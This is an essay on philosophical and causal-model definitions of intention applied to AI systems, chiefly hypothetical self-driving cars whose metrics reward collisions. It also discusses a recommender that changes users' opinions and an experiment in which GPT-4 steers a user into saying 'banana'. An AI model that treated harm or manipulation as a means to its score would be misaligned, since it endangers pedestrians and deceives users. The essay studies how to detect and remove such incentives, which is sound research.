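Much of the later work on the subject starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), which examines actions by asking "Why?" and then asking it again about each answer. The man pumping poisoned water into a house's cistern moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to earn his wages. He intends everything in this chain. He doesn't intend the poisoning, because it isn't in the chain, but it would be if he were pumping in order to kill the people in the house. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, that people deciding what to do go through the same chain in reverse, from the end to the means.

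According to the philosopher Bennett in *Morality and Consequences*, what you intend depends on which of your beliefs explain your behaviour, and you can be certain that something will happen without that belief explaining anything you do.

The reasons for a car's manoeuvre have to come from its software's calculation. Some philosophers doubt that software can have reasons at all, so "reason" here means only something that made one manoeuvre score higher than another. The car that optimises for a clear path turned towards the pedestrian because that made a collision more likely. A collision raised the score because it would clear the path, which is the last reason in the chain. The car that optimises for saving time kept going because that saved time. Its software also estimated the chance of a collision, but that estimate was not among the reasons it kept going.

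Anscombe also compared a man's shopping list with the list made by a detective who follows him round the shop. If a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, while the detective changes his list. A car's prediction of a collision can work like either list. When the pedestrian jumps aside, the car that saves seconds and the clear-path car both lower their estimates of the chance of a collision, as the detective would correct his list. But the clear-path car then turns the wheel to bring its estimate back up, as the shopper would change what is in his basket.

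### Would the car keep a collision on course?

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman objects to treating intentions as mere combinations of desires and beliefs. He argues that people are planners who settle in advance on what they will do. On his account, someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about, rejects plans that conflict with it, and keeps adjusting their conduct until it happens.

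Small changes to the crosswalk example can test for each mark. The first lets the car dim its headlights, which takes no extra time and adds 0.10 to the chance of a collision. This tests whether the car looks for ways to cause one. The second lets the car swerve slightly and pass the pedestrian safely without delay, which tests whether it rejects plans that conflict with a collision. In the third, the pedestrian steps sideways within the lane, which tests whether the car adjusts. Following the pedestrian restores the 0.30 chance of a collision but takes two seconds longer, while keeping to the original line leaves the chance at 0.02.

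| Change to the scene | Wiper minutes | Seconds saved | Clear path | Bumper contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimming the headlights makes a collision likelier | tie | tie | dims them | dims them |
| A free swerve avoids the pedestrian | tie | tie | rejects it | rejects it |
| The pedestrian steps sideways in the lane | tie | keeps its line | follows | follows |
| The pedestrian walks off to the pavement | tie | drives on | drives on | follows |

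The clear-path car and the contact counter show all three marks. Dimming the headlights while aiming raises the chance of a clear path from 0.65 to 0.70, and the free swerve lowers it to 0.50. The car that saves seconds shows none of the marks, because its score doesn't change with the likelihood of a collision. The wiper car shows none either, because all its options score the same.

As before, only the contact counter follows the pedestrian onto the pavement, because for that car the collision is an end. For the clear-path car, the collision was a means of clearing the lane, so it is no longer needed once the lane is empty. No longer needing a means does not show that it was only a side effect. Similarly, somebody who books a taxi to the airport intends to take it, even if they cancel when a friend offers a lift.

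The ties in the second row are worrying for a different reason. A considerate driver would swerve to avoid a pedestrian if it took no extra time. A car that minimises travel time aims neither to hit the pedestrian nor to avoid them. It scores the swerve the same as driving straight on, so its tie-breaking rule decides which it does.

Bratman's account fits cars less well where it concerns commitment. A person who has settled on a plan doesn't usually keep reconsidering it. Driving software may recalculate its plan several times a second, so it stays on a collision course only because that course keeps scoring best on the same metric. When two options tie, a person picks one and sticks to it, whereas the simulated car kept switching between equally safe lanes. Software of this kind may have no intentions if an intention requires a standing commitment, but the clear-path car and the contact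 counter qualify if it only requires adjusting behaviour towards a result.

### Double effect

Philosophers developed the distinction between means and side effects largely to decide when people may cause harm. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, says that people directly intend their ends and the means they choose to reach them. Foot borrows Jeremy Bentham's term "oblique intention" for results that people foresee but that are neither ends nor means. The law also uses this notion for some practically certain side effects. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, it is sometimes permissible to bring about obliquely what it would be wrong to intend directly.

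The usual illustration compares two pilots. Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* quotes Bratman's version at length. In it, Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the enemy's population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that this will destroy the school next door, killing the children inside. After much worry, he has decided that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs the children's deaths. Both pilots expect the same deaths. If the school moved to another town, Terror Bomber would have to change his route, but Strategic Bomber would still fly to the plant.

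The clear-path car corresponds to Terror Bomber and the car that saves seconds to Strategic Bomber, but the doctrine doesn't excuse the car that saves seconds. The traditional versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also require a good effect large enough to make up for the harm. At $20 an hour, six seconds of a passenger's time are worth about three cents, and the car took a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone to save that time. Plausible versions also require people to minimise the harm they foresee. This car doesn't, because it has no preference for swerving even when a swerve would lose no time. Foot makes a similar point by comparing merchants who sell cooking oil they know is poisonous with gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers need people to die, but Foot says both groups would count as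 murderers both morally and legally.

A risk can also be a means when the harm itself is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes intending to impose a risk of death from intending to cause death. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient intends the risk but not the death. Soni and Fox's vehicle also fits this description, because the risk of a crash helps it make progress but a crash counts as a loss.

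### The main objection, and a reply

Bennett accepts, at least to begin with, that Terror Bomber intends the deaths and Strategic Bomber doesn't, but he denies that this makes a moral difference. He starts with a test of whether the pilot would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die.

Whether each pilot would still fly if he believed that no civilians would die depends on which of his other beliefs also change. If no others change, Terror Bomber still believes that his raid will break the enemy's morale, so both pilots fly. If each pilot changes every belief that his views about cause and effect would lead him to change, both stay at home, because Strategic Bomber thinks that he can't destroy the plant without killing civilians and now infers that it will survive. The pilots make different choices only if they change their beliefs about what the deaths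 would cause but keep their beliefs about what causes the deaths. Terror Bomber then expects morale to hold and cancels the raid, while Strategic Bomber still expects to destroy the plant and flies.

The same restriction gives the expected results at the crosswalk. If we set the chance of a collision to zero for every manoeuvre and recalculate only what collisions cause, aiming gives the clear-path car a score of 0.50, the same as yielding, so it has no reason to aim. The car that saves seconds still gains six seconds by proceeding. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, base a formal definition of intention on the related question of whether another action would have been as good if it were guaranteed to cause the same result.

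Bennett doubts that such a technical difference should carry moral weight. Both pilots would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, one because the deaths will lower morale and the other because they are evidence that his bombs hit the plant. Both would rather achieve their aims without killing anyone, but both will use all their skill to stay on a path that leads to the deaths.

One reply is that if a civilian survives the bombing, Terror Bomber has a reason to drop another bomb and Strategic Bomber doesn't. Foot gives a similar example, in which the driver of a runaway tram steers it onto a track with one man on it instead of five. If that man finds a foothold and survives, the driver doesn't "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". But a judge who plans to hang an innocent man to appease rioters has to make sure that he dies.

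Bennett answers that this matters only if the deaths are uncertain, while the doctrine is supposed to apply even when they are certain. Foot agrees that the reply therefore can't defend the doctrine. But deaths at a crosswalk are never certain, and the clear-path car is much more likely to hit the pedestrian than the car that saves seconds. So even if Bennett is right about the morality of the two raids, an engineer or a regulator has good reason to care whether a collision is a means, because a car for which collisions are a means will work around whatever protects the pedestrian.

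Warren Quinn (1989) gives a different reply in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, arguing that using people in this way is worse because it presumes that they are available for one's own purposes. Bennett thinks the appeal to using people is confused, and asks whether Strategic Bomber is supposed to be treating the civilians as ends. Foot ultimately explains the cases by another distinction, between the duty not to injure people and the weaker duty to help them. The tram driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible, but the judge injures one person to help others. By that standard, the car that saves seconds is closer to the judge than to the tram driver, because it can avoid injuring anyone by stopping. It risks an injury for a small benefit to its passenger, and under Foot's distinction it makes no difference whether the collision is a means.

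Di Nucci objects that the story of the two pilots doesn't specify enough. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school on purpose if that had been his only way of weakening the enemy, so the pilots may differ in their opportunities rather than in what they are willing to do. Di Nucci also tested the supposed intuition that the two raids differ morally, and reports that he found no evidence for it.

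His point about opportunities applies to cars. Suppose the car that optimises seconds saved comes to a narrow alley where a person is standing in the way and will stay for another minute. Waiting saves nothing. Driving at the person has a 0.30 chance of knocking them aside and saving 60 seconds, an expected saving of 18 seconds, so the car drives at them. Its software and metric are the same as before, but the collision is now a means of saving time. To tell whether a car intends a collision, one therefore has to know how the collision would affect its score in that situation, as well as which metric it optimises.

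### Blown to pieces, but not killed

The distinction between means and side effects has a weakness that philosophers call the *closeness problem*. In Foot's example, a fat man leading a party of potholers gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. They could blow him up and then argue that they intended only to blast him out of the hole, not to kill him. Foot calls this version of the doctrine ridiculous, but admits that it is hard to say how close a result must be to what people are aiming at before it counts as part of their aim.

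Bennett shows that the problem extends to terror bombing. Terror Bomber wants the enemy to believe, until the war ends, that many civilians are dead. This requires the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" only until then. If they came back to life after the surrender, his plan would still have worked. By Bennett's own test, then, Terror Bomber intends a long period of inoperativeness and merely foresees that it will be permanent, so he doesn't intend to kill anyone.

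Bennett gives an example in which the same reasoning is sensible, even though the argument looks like a trick. A politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December. He knows that the union will never recover, but he would have done the same if he had expected it to recover in January. He seems to have intended to put the union out of action for a month and merely expected the rest. If we ruled out dividing up a result in this way to reach the right conclusion about the bomber, we would reach the wrong one about the politician.

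A case in *Plans and their Accomplishment* shows that the problem isn't limited to permanent changes. Someone follows instructions to sneak into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He can say that he intended to kill a mammal and that whether it was human was irrelevant to his plan.

A similar argument applies to the clear-path car. Its score depends only on the lane being empty, so it would be just as high if the pedestrian flew over the bonnet and landed unhurt on the pavement. The contact-counting car's score depends only on the bumper touching a body or, if the software counts signals from a pressure sensor, on the signal alone. By Bennett's test, neither car intends an injury.

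The clear-path car intends the collision as well as the clear path, because aiming at a pedestrian helps it only through the collision. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, gives a similar answer to the claim that Terror Bomber intends only a scene of slaughter. Even if the pilot needs only the scene, he chose to produce it by killing people when he could have used holograms, so the killing is a means to the scene. The contact counter that works from a sensor likewise intends the touch that sets off the signal.

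This reply doesn't extend to injuries. Delaney describes a case by the philosopher Mark Johnston in which the enemy is in a fortress and sees the war only on screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. An attacker detonates the weapons to make the enemy surrender. The detonations change what the screens show but the deaths don't, so the deaths aren't a means to anything. Injuries at the crosswalk are like these deaths, because the force of the impact clears the lane whether or not it breaks any bones. The closeness problem therefore does little to weaken the claim that these two cars intend a collision, but it is a serious problem for the further claim that they intend to hurt people.

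### Attempts to close the gap

Some philosophers argue that someone who intends the act also intends the harm, because the two are the same thing. Bennett quotes Charles Fried's view that stabbing or crushing people "just are harming" them. As a claim about the meaning of the words, this is false, since a stabbing need not harm anyone. If it means that a particular stabbing was also a harming, it may be true, but it doesn't show that the harm was intended. If a man kills his wife by pulling a trigger, pulling the trigger and killing her are one action, but he may have intended only to pull the trigger.

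Delaney prefers to keep Foot's idea of closeness and apply it to the intentions themselves. If two results are close enough, a rational person can't intend one without the other, so anyone who intends to detonate a nuclear weapon over a city intends to kill its inhabitants. He warns against "backsolving", which means deciding that an act is wrong and then classifying its effects as intended or foreseen to suit that verdict. But he offers no precise standard of closeness, so he supports the idea only with reservations.

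Without that standard, it is unclear when a car that aims at contact also intends harm. An impact at 50 kilometres an hour seems inseparable from injury, while a touch at 0.2 metres per second, the speed of Soni and Fox's vehicle, is clearly separate from it. Somewhere between those speeds, the car would begin to intend harm, although nothing in its software would have changed except the speed.

Bennett discusses Gilbert Harman's suggested limit on how finely we should divide an intention. If a man has only ever thought of two results as one thing, it is wrong to say that he intends one and not the other. Driving software can also treat two results as one, for example with a single "collision" variable that doesn't distinguish touches from injuries. Under Harman's limit, the manufacturer could not then say that the car intended the touch but not the injury. But if engineers added a separate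 estimate of injuries without changing what the car aims at, the manufacturer could use that defence again, which is odd because the software would now represent the harm in more detail. Bennett makes a similar complaint about people, since the limit would stop applying to a bomber as soon as he thought of the distinction, even on a whim.

Quinn drops the appeal to closeness. He uses the term *direct agency* for cases where an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed as a result. The agent need not intend the harm itself, so it is enough that Terror Bomber intends his bombs to hit the civilians. The clear-path car and the contact counter both involve the pedestrian in this way. The car that saves seconds does not, because the pedestrian's involvement does not serve its purpose. This account gives the intuitive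 answer for the cars without having to settle whether they intend the pedestrian's broken bones.

The definition also covers people who seem innocent of anything serious. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, imagine that Jack wants to ask Mary out in a library without Sam watching. Jack tells Sam a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse, Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver kills him. Jack involved Sam to serve his own purpose, and Sam died as a result. Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from the exact aspect of Sam's involvement that was useful, which was his absence from the library, not his drive. But the useful aspect of Terror Bomber's raid was that people seemed dead, so that reply would excuse the bomber too. Fischer and colleagues point out that Quinn needs to say how closely the harm must be connected to the useful aspect, which is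 the question he wanted to avoid.

*Three Cheers for Double Effect* defends a version of Quinn's view that requires the agent to foresee the harm, a condition that would exclude Jack. McMahan (1994) goes further in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. He counts an act as direct agency if the agent intends some effect on a person and believes that this effect either is bad for them or is enough to cause significant harm, or a high probability of it. Terror Bomber believes that bombs landing on people will kill them, so his act counts as direct agency even if he strictly wants them only to look dead.

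McMahan illustrates the role of probability with two versions of a case about a wealthy uncle. In the first, you ask him to go out in the rain and roll up your car windows, and lightning kills him. In the second, you send him out because you want to inherit his money and hope lightning will kill him, though the chance is one in a million. The risk is the same in both, but you intend his death only in the second. The probability of an outcome therefore doesn't settle whether someone intends it. A car that aims at a pedestrian and misses seven times in ten still intends the collision, whereas a car that drives through a crowd to save time might be almost certain to hit someone without intending to.

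McMahan's version handles more cases than Quinn's, but it relies on a "high probability" for which he gives no figure. He also needs a list of exceptions, because summoning someone for jury duty deliberately restricts their liberty and yet seems unobjectionable. His condition also depends on what the agent "believes", which is hard to apply to cars. Software that predicts collisions but doesn't estimate injuries doesn't represent the impact as harmful, so it wouldn't meet the condition. Engineers who know that collisions injure people might meet it if they chose the metric with collisions in mind.

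Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, notes that a criterion of closeness is hard to find because intentions are fine-grained enough to exclude harm in nearly any situation. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two existing forms of the objection into a dilemma and argues that nobody has solved it.

### What people call intentional

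Whether people call a side effect intentional also depends on whether they approve of it. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profits. Half read that the programme would also harm the environment, and the other half that it would help. In both versions the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment at all and only wants to make money, and the programme has the predicted effect. Of those who read about harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of the others said he helped it intentionally. Many later experiments have found the same asymmetry.

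The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where it kills a workman. Many people would be inclined to say that this person intended the death. If the diversion saves five other workmen instead of the flower, the death looks like a side effect. In both cases, the person would have pulled the switch just as readily if the second track had been empty.

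If people call a harm intended because they already disapprove of it, they can't use the intention, as the doctrine of double effect does, to explain why the act was wrong. This is the same circular reasoning that Delaney calls backsolving, except that people may do it without noticing. He mentions that some theorists accept the result and treat "intended" as a partly moral word.

Knobe's experiment gives less reason to change the account of intention itself. He asked whether the chairman acted *intentionally*, and the man at the pump shows that someone can do a thing intentionally without intending it. In Bratman's view, Strategic Bomber likewise kills the children intentionally but doesn't intend to kill them. So the 82 per cent could be right that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, even if harming it was no part of his plan.

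The car that saves seconds is in much the same position as the chairman. Suppose it drives straight over the crosswalk, hitting the pedestrian but also letting an ambulance behind it through. If people judge cars as they judge chairmen, most would say that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally, and few would say that it helped the ambulance intentionally. Those answers would help anyone who has to predict what a jury will say. But the software proceeded because doing so saved six seconds, and neither the pedestrian nor the ambulance affected its score.

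## Testing for intention with a causal model

A formal test for intention has to turn reasons, such as "the software proceeded because it would save six seconds", into a calculation. Researchers haven't agreed on how to do this. According to *Towards Responsible AI*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multi-agent systems, call the attempt to define intention formally the road to hell. Older computer models of agents usually treat intentions as basic, alongside beliefs and desires, and Ward and colleagues point out that these models are hard to combine with machine learning. They define intention using a causal model and a score, and driving software that plans by predicting outcomes has both.

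### A causal diagram with a decision in it

The definition uses a *structural causal influence model* (SCIM), which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes as a hybrid of a causal model and a decision diagram. It contains a decision that the agent makes, a utility (the score the agent tries to maximise), and chance variables for everything else that matters. Every variable except the decision has a rule that determines its value from the variables with arrows pointing into it. All the randomness comes from separate background variables, and Ward and colleagues call a complete assignment of values to them a *setting*. The setting and the agent's policy together determine the values of all the other variables in the model.

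In the crosswalk example, the decision is the car's choice of manoeuvre, and the background variables describe the pedestrian. Suppose that 2 pedestrians in 100 are so slow that the car hits them if it proceeds or aims. Another 28 are quicker, so the car hits them only if it aims, and the other 70 always jump clear. Half of all pedestrians would leave the lane unprompted, regardless of their speed. These figures reproduce the collision probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.30, and they give six settings of the background variables (three speeds, each with a pedestrian who would leave or stay).

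An *intervention* replaces one variable's rule and leaves the others unchanged. For example, a modeller can make a collision happen whatever the car does and then recalculate the score.

### Guaranteeing the result

In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intended to cause a result if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same result. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

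Guaranteeing a collision means that the collisions the chosen manoeuvre would have caused still happen under the alternative, not that every encounter ends in one. If the car aims at pedestrians, it hits 30 in 100. To test that choice against yielding, we imagine that the car stops and something else knocks the same 30 people out of the lane.

The car that optimises seconds saved scores 6 for proceeding and 0 for yielding. If the same 2 pedestrians in 100 were hit even when the car yielded, yielding would still score 0, so the car doesn't intend the collision. If the car instead saved the six seconds even when it yielded, yielding would score 6, the same as proceeding, so the car does intend to save the time.

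The clear-path car scores 0.65 for aiming and 0.50 for yielding. Guaranteeing either the collisions or the clear path raises its score for yielding to 0.65, so the car intends both. The contact counter scores 0.30 for aiming and 0 for yielding. Guaranteeing the contacts raises its score for yielding to 0.30, so it intends them. The wiper car intends nothing by its choice of manoeuvre, because yielding is already as good as proceeding before we guarantee any outcome.

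| Metric | Chosen manoeuvre | Its score | Yielding | Yielding with the collisions guaranteed | Does the car intend the collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiper minutes | proceed (by default) | equal | equal | equal | no |
| Seconds saved | proceed | 6 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Chance that the path clears | aim | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | yes |
| Bumper contacts | aim | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | yes |

In the alley where someone is blocking the way, the car that optimises seconds saved has an expected score of 18 for driving at the person and 0 for waiting. If the collisions were guaranteed to happen even if the car waited, waiting would also score 18, so in this case the same car does intend the collisions.

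### Several reasons at once

The simple version fails when an agent needs more than one reason to act. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. None of these benefits alone would persuade her to give. Guaranteeing just one of them therefore doesn't make keeping the money as good as giving it away, so the simple version would imply that she intended none of them.

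Their refined test applies to sets of results. A result counts as intended if it belongs to a set that passes the test and no smaller part of that set would pass. Donating also signs Alice up for the charity's newsletter, but the set passes without the newsletter, so she doesn't intend to get it.

Once each collision counts as 100 lost seconds, the car that saves seconds has two reasons to proceed rather than aim at pedestrians. Proceeding scores 4 (6 − 2) and aiming scores −26 (4 − 30). If aiming were guaranteed to save the full six seconds, its score would rise only to −24. If aiming instead caused only the collisions that proceeding would have caused, it would score 2. With both changes it would score 4, the same as proceeding. The car therefore prefers proceeding to aiming in order to save time and to avoid hitting the 28 pedestrians in 100 whom only aiming would have hit. The two in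 100 it still hits play no part in this choice, because aiming would have hit them too.

### Which collisions count

The final refinement concerns luck. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes a signal doesn't get through, and a submarine picks a direction at random and happens to hit the mines. The spy wanted this to happen but didn't intentionally cause it. The full definition therefore also specifies the settings in which the guarantee applies, and it includes no more settings than the test needs. The central condition is

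E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed in W as under π]

Here π is the chosen policy, π̂ the alternative, U the score, Y the set of results and W the settings in which we guarantee them (strictly, each result in Y has its own set of settings). An agent intentionally causes a result if that result is in Y, the actual setting is in W, and removing anything from Y or W would make the inequality false.

For the clear-path car, aiming beats yielding by 0.15. Guaranteeing a collision helps to close this gap only if the pedestrian would otherwise have stayed in the lane. Those cases contribute 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, which closes the gap exactly. Guaranteeing collisions with pedestrians who were about to leave adds nothing, so minimality removes those settings from W. In a thousand encounters, the car aims every time and hits 300 people, but under the full definition it intentionally causes only 150 of those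 collisions.

This result is odd because the car caused all 300 collisions, whereas the spy made no difference to the submarine that found the mines by chance. The car gained nothing from half of the collisions, but it couldn't tell which ones when it turned the wheel. Similarly, a robber who shoots a man for his wallet still meant to shoot him, even if the wallet turns out to be empty. Anyone deciding whether to let the car on the road would do better to ask whether it intends a collision in any setting, which it does.

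### Paths from the decision to the score

Sometimes the diagram is enough to rule out intention without any numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause a result only if the result lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to the result, the alternative would produce the same result, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the result to the utility, guaranteeing the result doesn't affect the utility. In both cases, minimality removes the result from the set. In the diagram for the car that saves seconds, no arrow leaves the collision, so that car can't intend a collision.

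A path from an action through a result to the agent's score doesn't prove that the agent intends the result. The matching theorem shows only that, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of rules and probabilities would make the agent intend the result. With the 100-second penalty, a path runs from the manoeuvre through the collision to the score, but the car doesn't intend to hit anyone.

The same path is the graphical condition for what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive over a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing only its decision's effect on that variable would change its expected score. Under the penalty, the best policy is to proceed, which scores 4. If the car hit as many people as it would by aiming at them, with everything else as it is when the car proceeds, it would score 6 − 30 = −24. The car therefore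 has an instrumental control incentive over collisions, even though it gains by preventing them. Ward and colleagues' test distinguishes this car from one that gains by causing them.

Everitt and colleagues use their condition to redesign objectives. In their example, a system recommends posts to maximise clicks, and it can get more clicks by changing users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of users' original preferences. Changing users' opinions then no longer increases the system's reward, but showing them posts they like still does.

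The clear-path car could be changed in a similar way, by rewarding it for the predicted chance that the pedestrian leaves unprompted. All three manoeuvres would then score 0.50, and the car would no longer intend a collision. It would have no reason to avoid one either, so its tie-breaking rule would choose the manoeuvre. The repair in the first section counts a clear path only when nobody gets hurt. Under that repair, a collision still affects the score but lowers it, so the car yields. Because the harm is so serious, penalising the car for a collision is much safer than leaving its score unaffected.

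### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition

Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines intention in two steps. First, an agent *intends to affect* a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good once the variable was fixed at the value the agent's chosen action would produce. The variable can again belong to a minimal set. Second, the agent *intends to bring about* a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better. The second step covers cases like the surgeon's dangerous operation, where the surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives but doesn't intend the patient's death.

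Ward and colleagues show that the second step can give the wrong answer. They describe an algorithm that earns a reward when a user watches its videos and can choose to show addictive ones. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but one it can't influence. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the watching that happens while the user is asleep but not the ordinary watching, even though it chose the addictive videos to get the ordinary watching. Under their own definition, an agent can intentionally cause a result only if its decision was an actual cause of that result in its own model of the world, so a car that will hit the pedestrian whatever it does can't hit them intentionally.

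The older definition arguably handles the clear-path car better. A collision is certain to clear the path, which otherwise clears half the time. By that definition, the car therefore intends to bring about a collision, and the 300 collisions aren't divided into intended and unintended halves.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness that doesn't require intention. It starts with how much more likely the action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, and falls if the alternative was costly:

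blameworthiness = (increase in probability) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

A larger number *N* gives less weight to costs. Proceeding instead of yielding raises the chance of a collision by 0.02 and saves six seconds. With *N* at 60 seconds, the degree of blame is 0.02 × 54/60 = 0.018. For aiming, the degree approaches 0.30 as *N* grows. The car that saves seconds is therefore to blame for its collisions to some degree, though it doesn't intend them.

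### Testing the car from outside

These calculations require access to the car's score and its model of the world, which outsiders rarely have. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the test that uses only behaviour. It draws on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that an agent is, roughly, anything that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In this version, a system intended a result if guaranteeing that result changes its policy, with the same minimality conditions as before.

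Ward and colleagues tried this on agents trained to play the video game CoinRun and on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed, but if the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple". When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

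The two forms of the test provably agree under two assumptions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it follows a highest-scoring policy under every possible intervention. It must also choose its policy over the alternative only when its policy scores strictly higher.

The proof relies on the fact that guaranteeing the results of aiming doesn't change the score for aiming, because those results would have happened anyway. If the car then switches to yielding, yielding must now score at least as high as aiming, so the car intended what we guaranteed. Conversely, an optimal car switches if the guarantee makes yielding score higher, and the second assumption makes it switch if the scores are equal.

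At the crosswalk, the two manoeuvres always score the same once the intended result is guaranteed: 0.65 for the clear-path car, 0.30 for the contact counter, and 6 for the car that saves seconds. Software that keeps its previous plan when scores tie would keep aiming, and the behavioural test would miss the intention. A tester could avoid this by adding a tiny penalty for turning the wheel, so that yielding scores higher.

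Robust optimality is a much stronger assumption. Ward and colleagues support its use by citing *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that any agent that adapts well enough to a large range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. But the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying images. It doesn't apply to a car, because the car's manoeuvre affects where the pedestrian ends up.

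Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that do act on their surroundings. If an agent can achieve a wide range of goals with several steps, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probability *p* of each outcome of an action, with an error of at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *n* is the largest number of steps and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Suppose a car performs perfectly on goals of up to 101 steps, so that δ is 0. For aiming, with *p* at 0.30, the error is at most about 0.065, so the policy must reflect the fact that aiming is dangerous. For proceeding, with *p* at 0.02, the limit is about 0.02, so the policy might treat the risk as zero. The theorem therefore gives more support to the claim that a car knows what aiming does than to the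 claim that it knows the risk of simply driving on.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything around them. These results apply to agents that can pursue many different goals, but a car trained on one metric may have learned to pursue only one. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a world model.

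Systems that aren't robustly optimal can also respond to things that are irrelevant to their goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents on small grids where they sometimes needed a key to open a door. They handled this well, but when the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agents' behaviour. If a tester gave such an agent the key at the start and its route changed, the behavioural test would count the agent as intending to get the key, even though the key was useless.

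### Contact, injury and the choice of variables

The closeness problem arises again here, because both forms of the test depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the model for the contact counter has separate variables for contact and injury, with arrows from contact to injury and to the score. Guaranteeing the injuries without the contacts leaves yielding at 0, so the car intends the contact but not the injury. If the model instead has a single variable for being hit and hurt, guaranteeing it raises yielding to 0.30, so the car intends the combined event.

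Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in a version of the trolley problem where the side track loops back to the main line. The diverted trolley spares five people only because it hits a man on the loop and stops. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If the model has a variable only for his death, that person intends the death. They suggest that the simpler model suits someone who can't imagine the man being hit without dying.

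This suggests using the variables in the car's own software. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) uses a logic with a similar limit, where an agent can intend only what its decision problem can express. A car whose software represents contact but not injury would then intend only contact. That would give its manufacturer the wrong incentive, because it could avoid a finding that the car intends injury by leaving injuries out of the software.

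With some choices of variables, the test can even miss an injury that earns the car points. Suppose a car scores one point for each contact and another for each injury, and every contact injures someone. Aiming then scores 0.60 and yielding scores 0. Guaranteeing the contacts raises the score for yielding to 0.60, because the injuries follow, while guaranteeing only the injuries raises it to 0.30. If the model contains only the manoeuvre, the contact, the injury and the total score, minimality excludes the injury, so the car doesn't count as intending it.

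Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a student studies both for good grades and for the job they will bring. In their model, the student doesn't intend to get the job, so they correct it by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment from good grades. The crosswalk model can be changed in the same way, by adding a separate variable for the points earned by contact. Guaranteeing both those points and the injuries raises yielding to 0.60, and guaranteeing only one of them isn't enough, so under this model the car intends the injury, even though the car and its score haven't changed.

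### The choice of alternatives

The tester also has to choose which alternative actions to compare. The clear-path car intentionally causes 150 collisions per thousand encounters if the alternative is yielding, but 140 if it is proceeding. The number is lower because proceeding would also have hit the slow pedestrians, so hitting them is no reason to choose aiming over proceeding.

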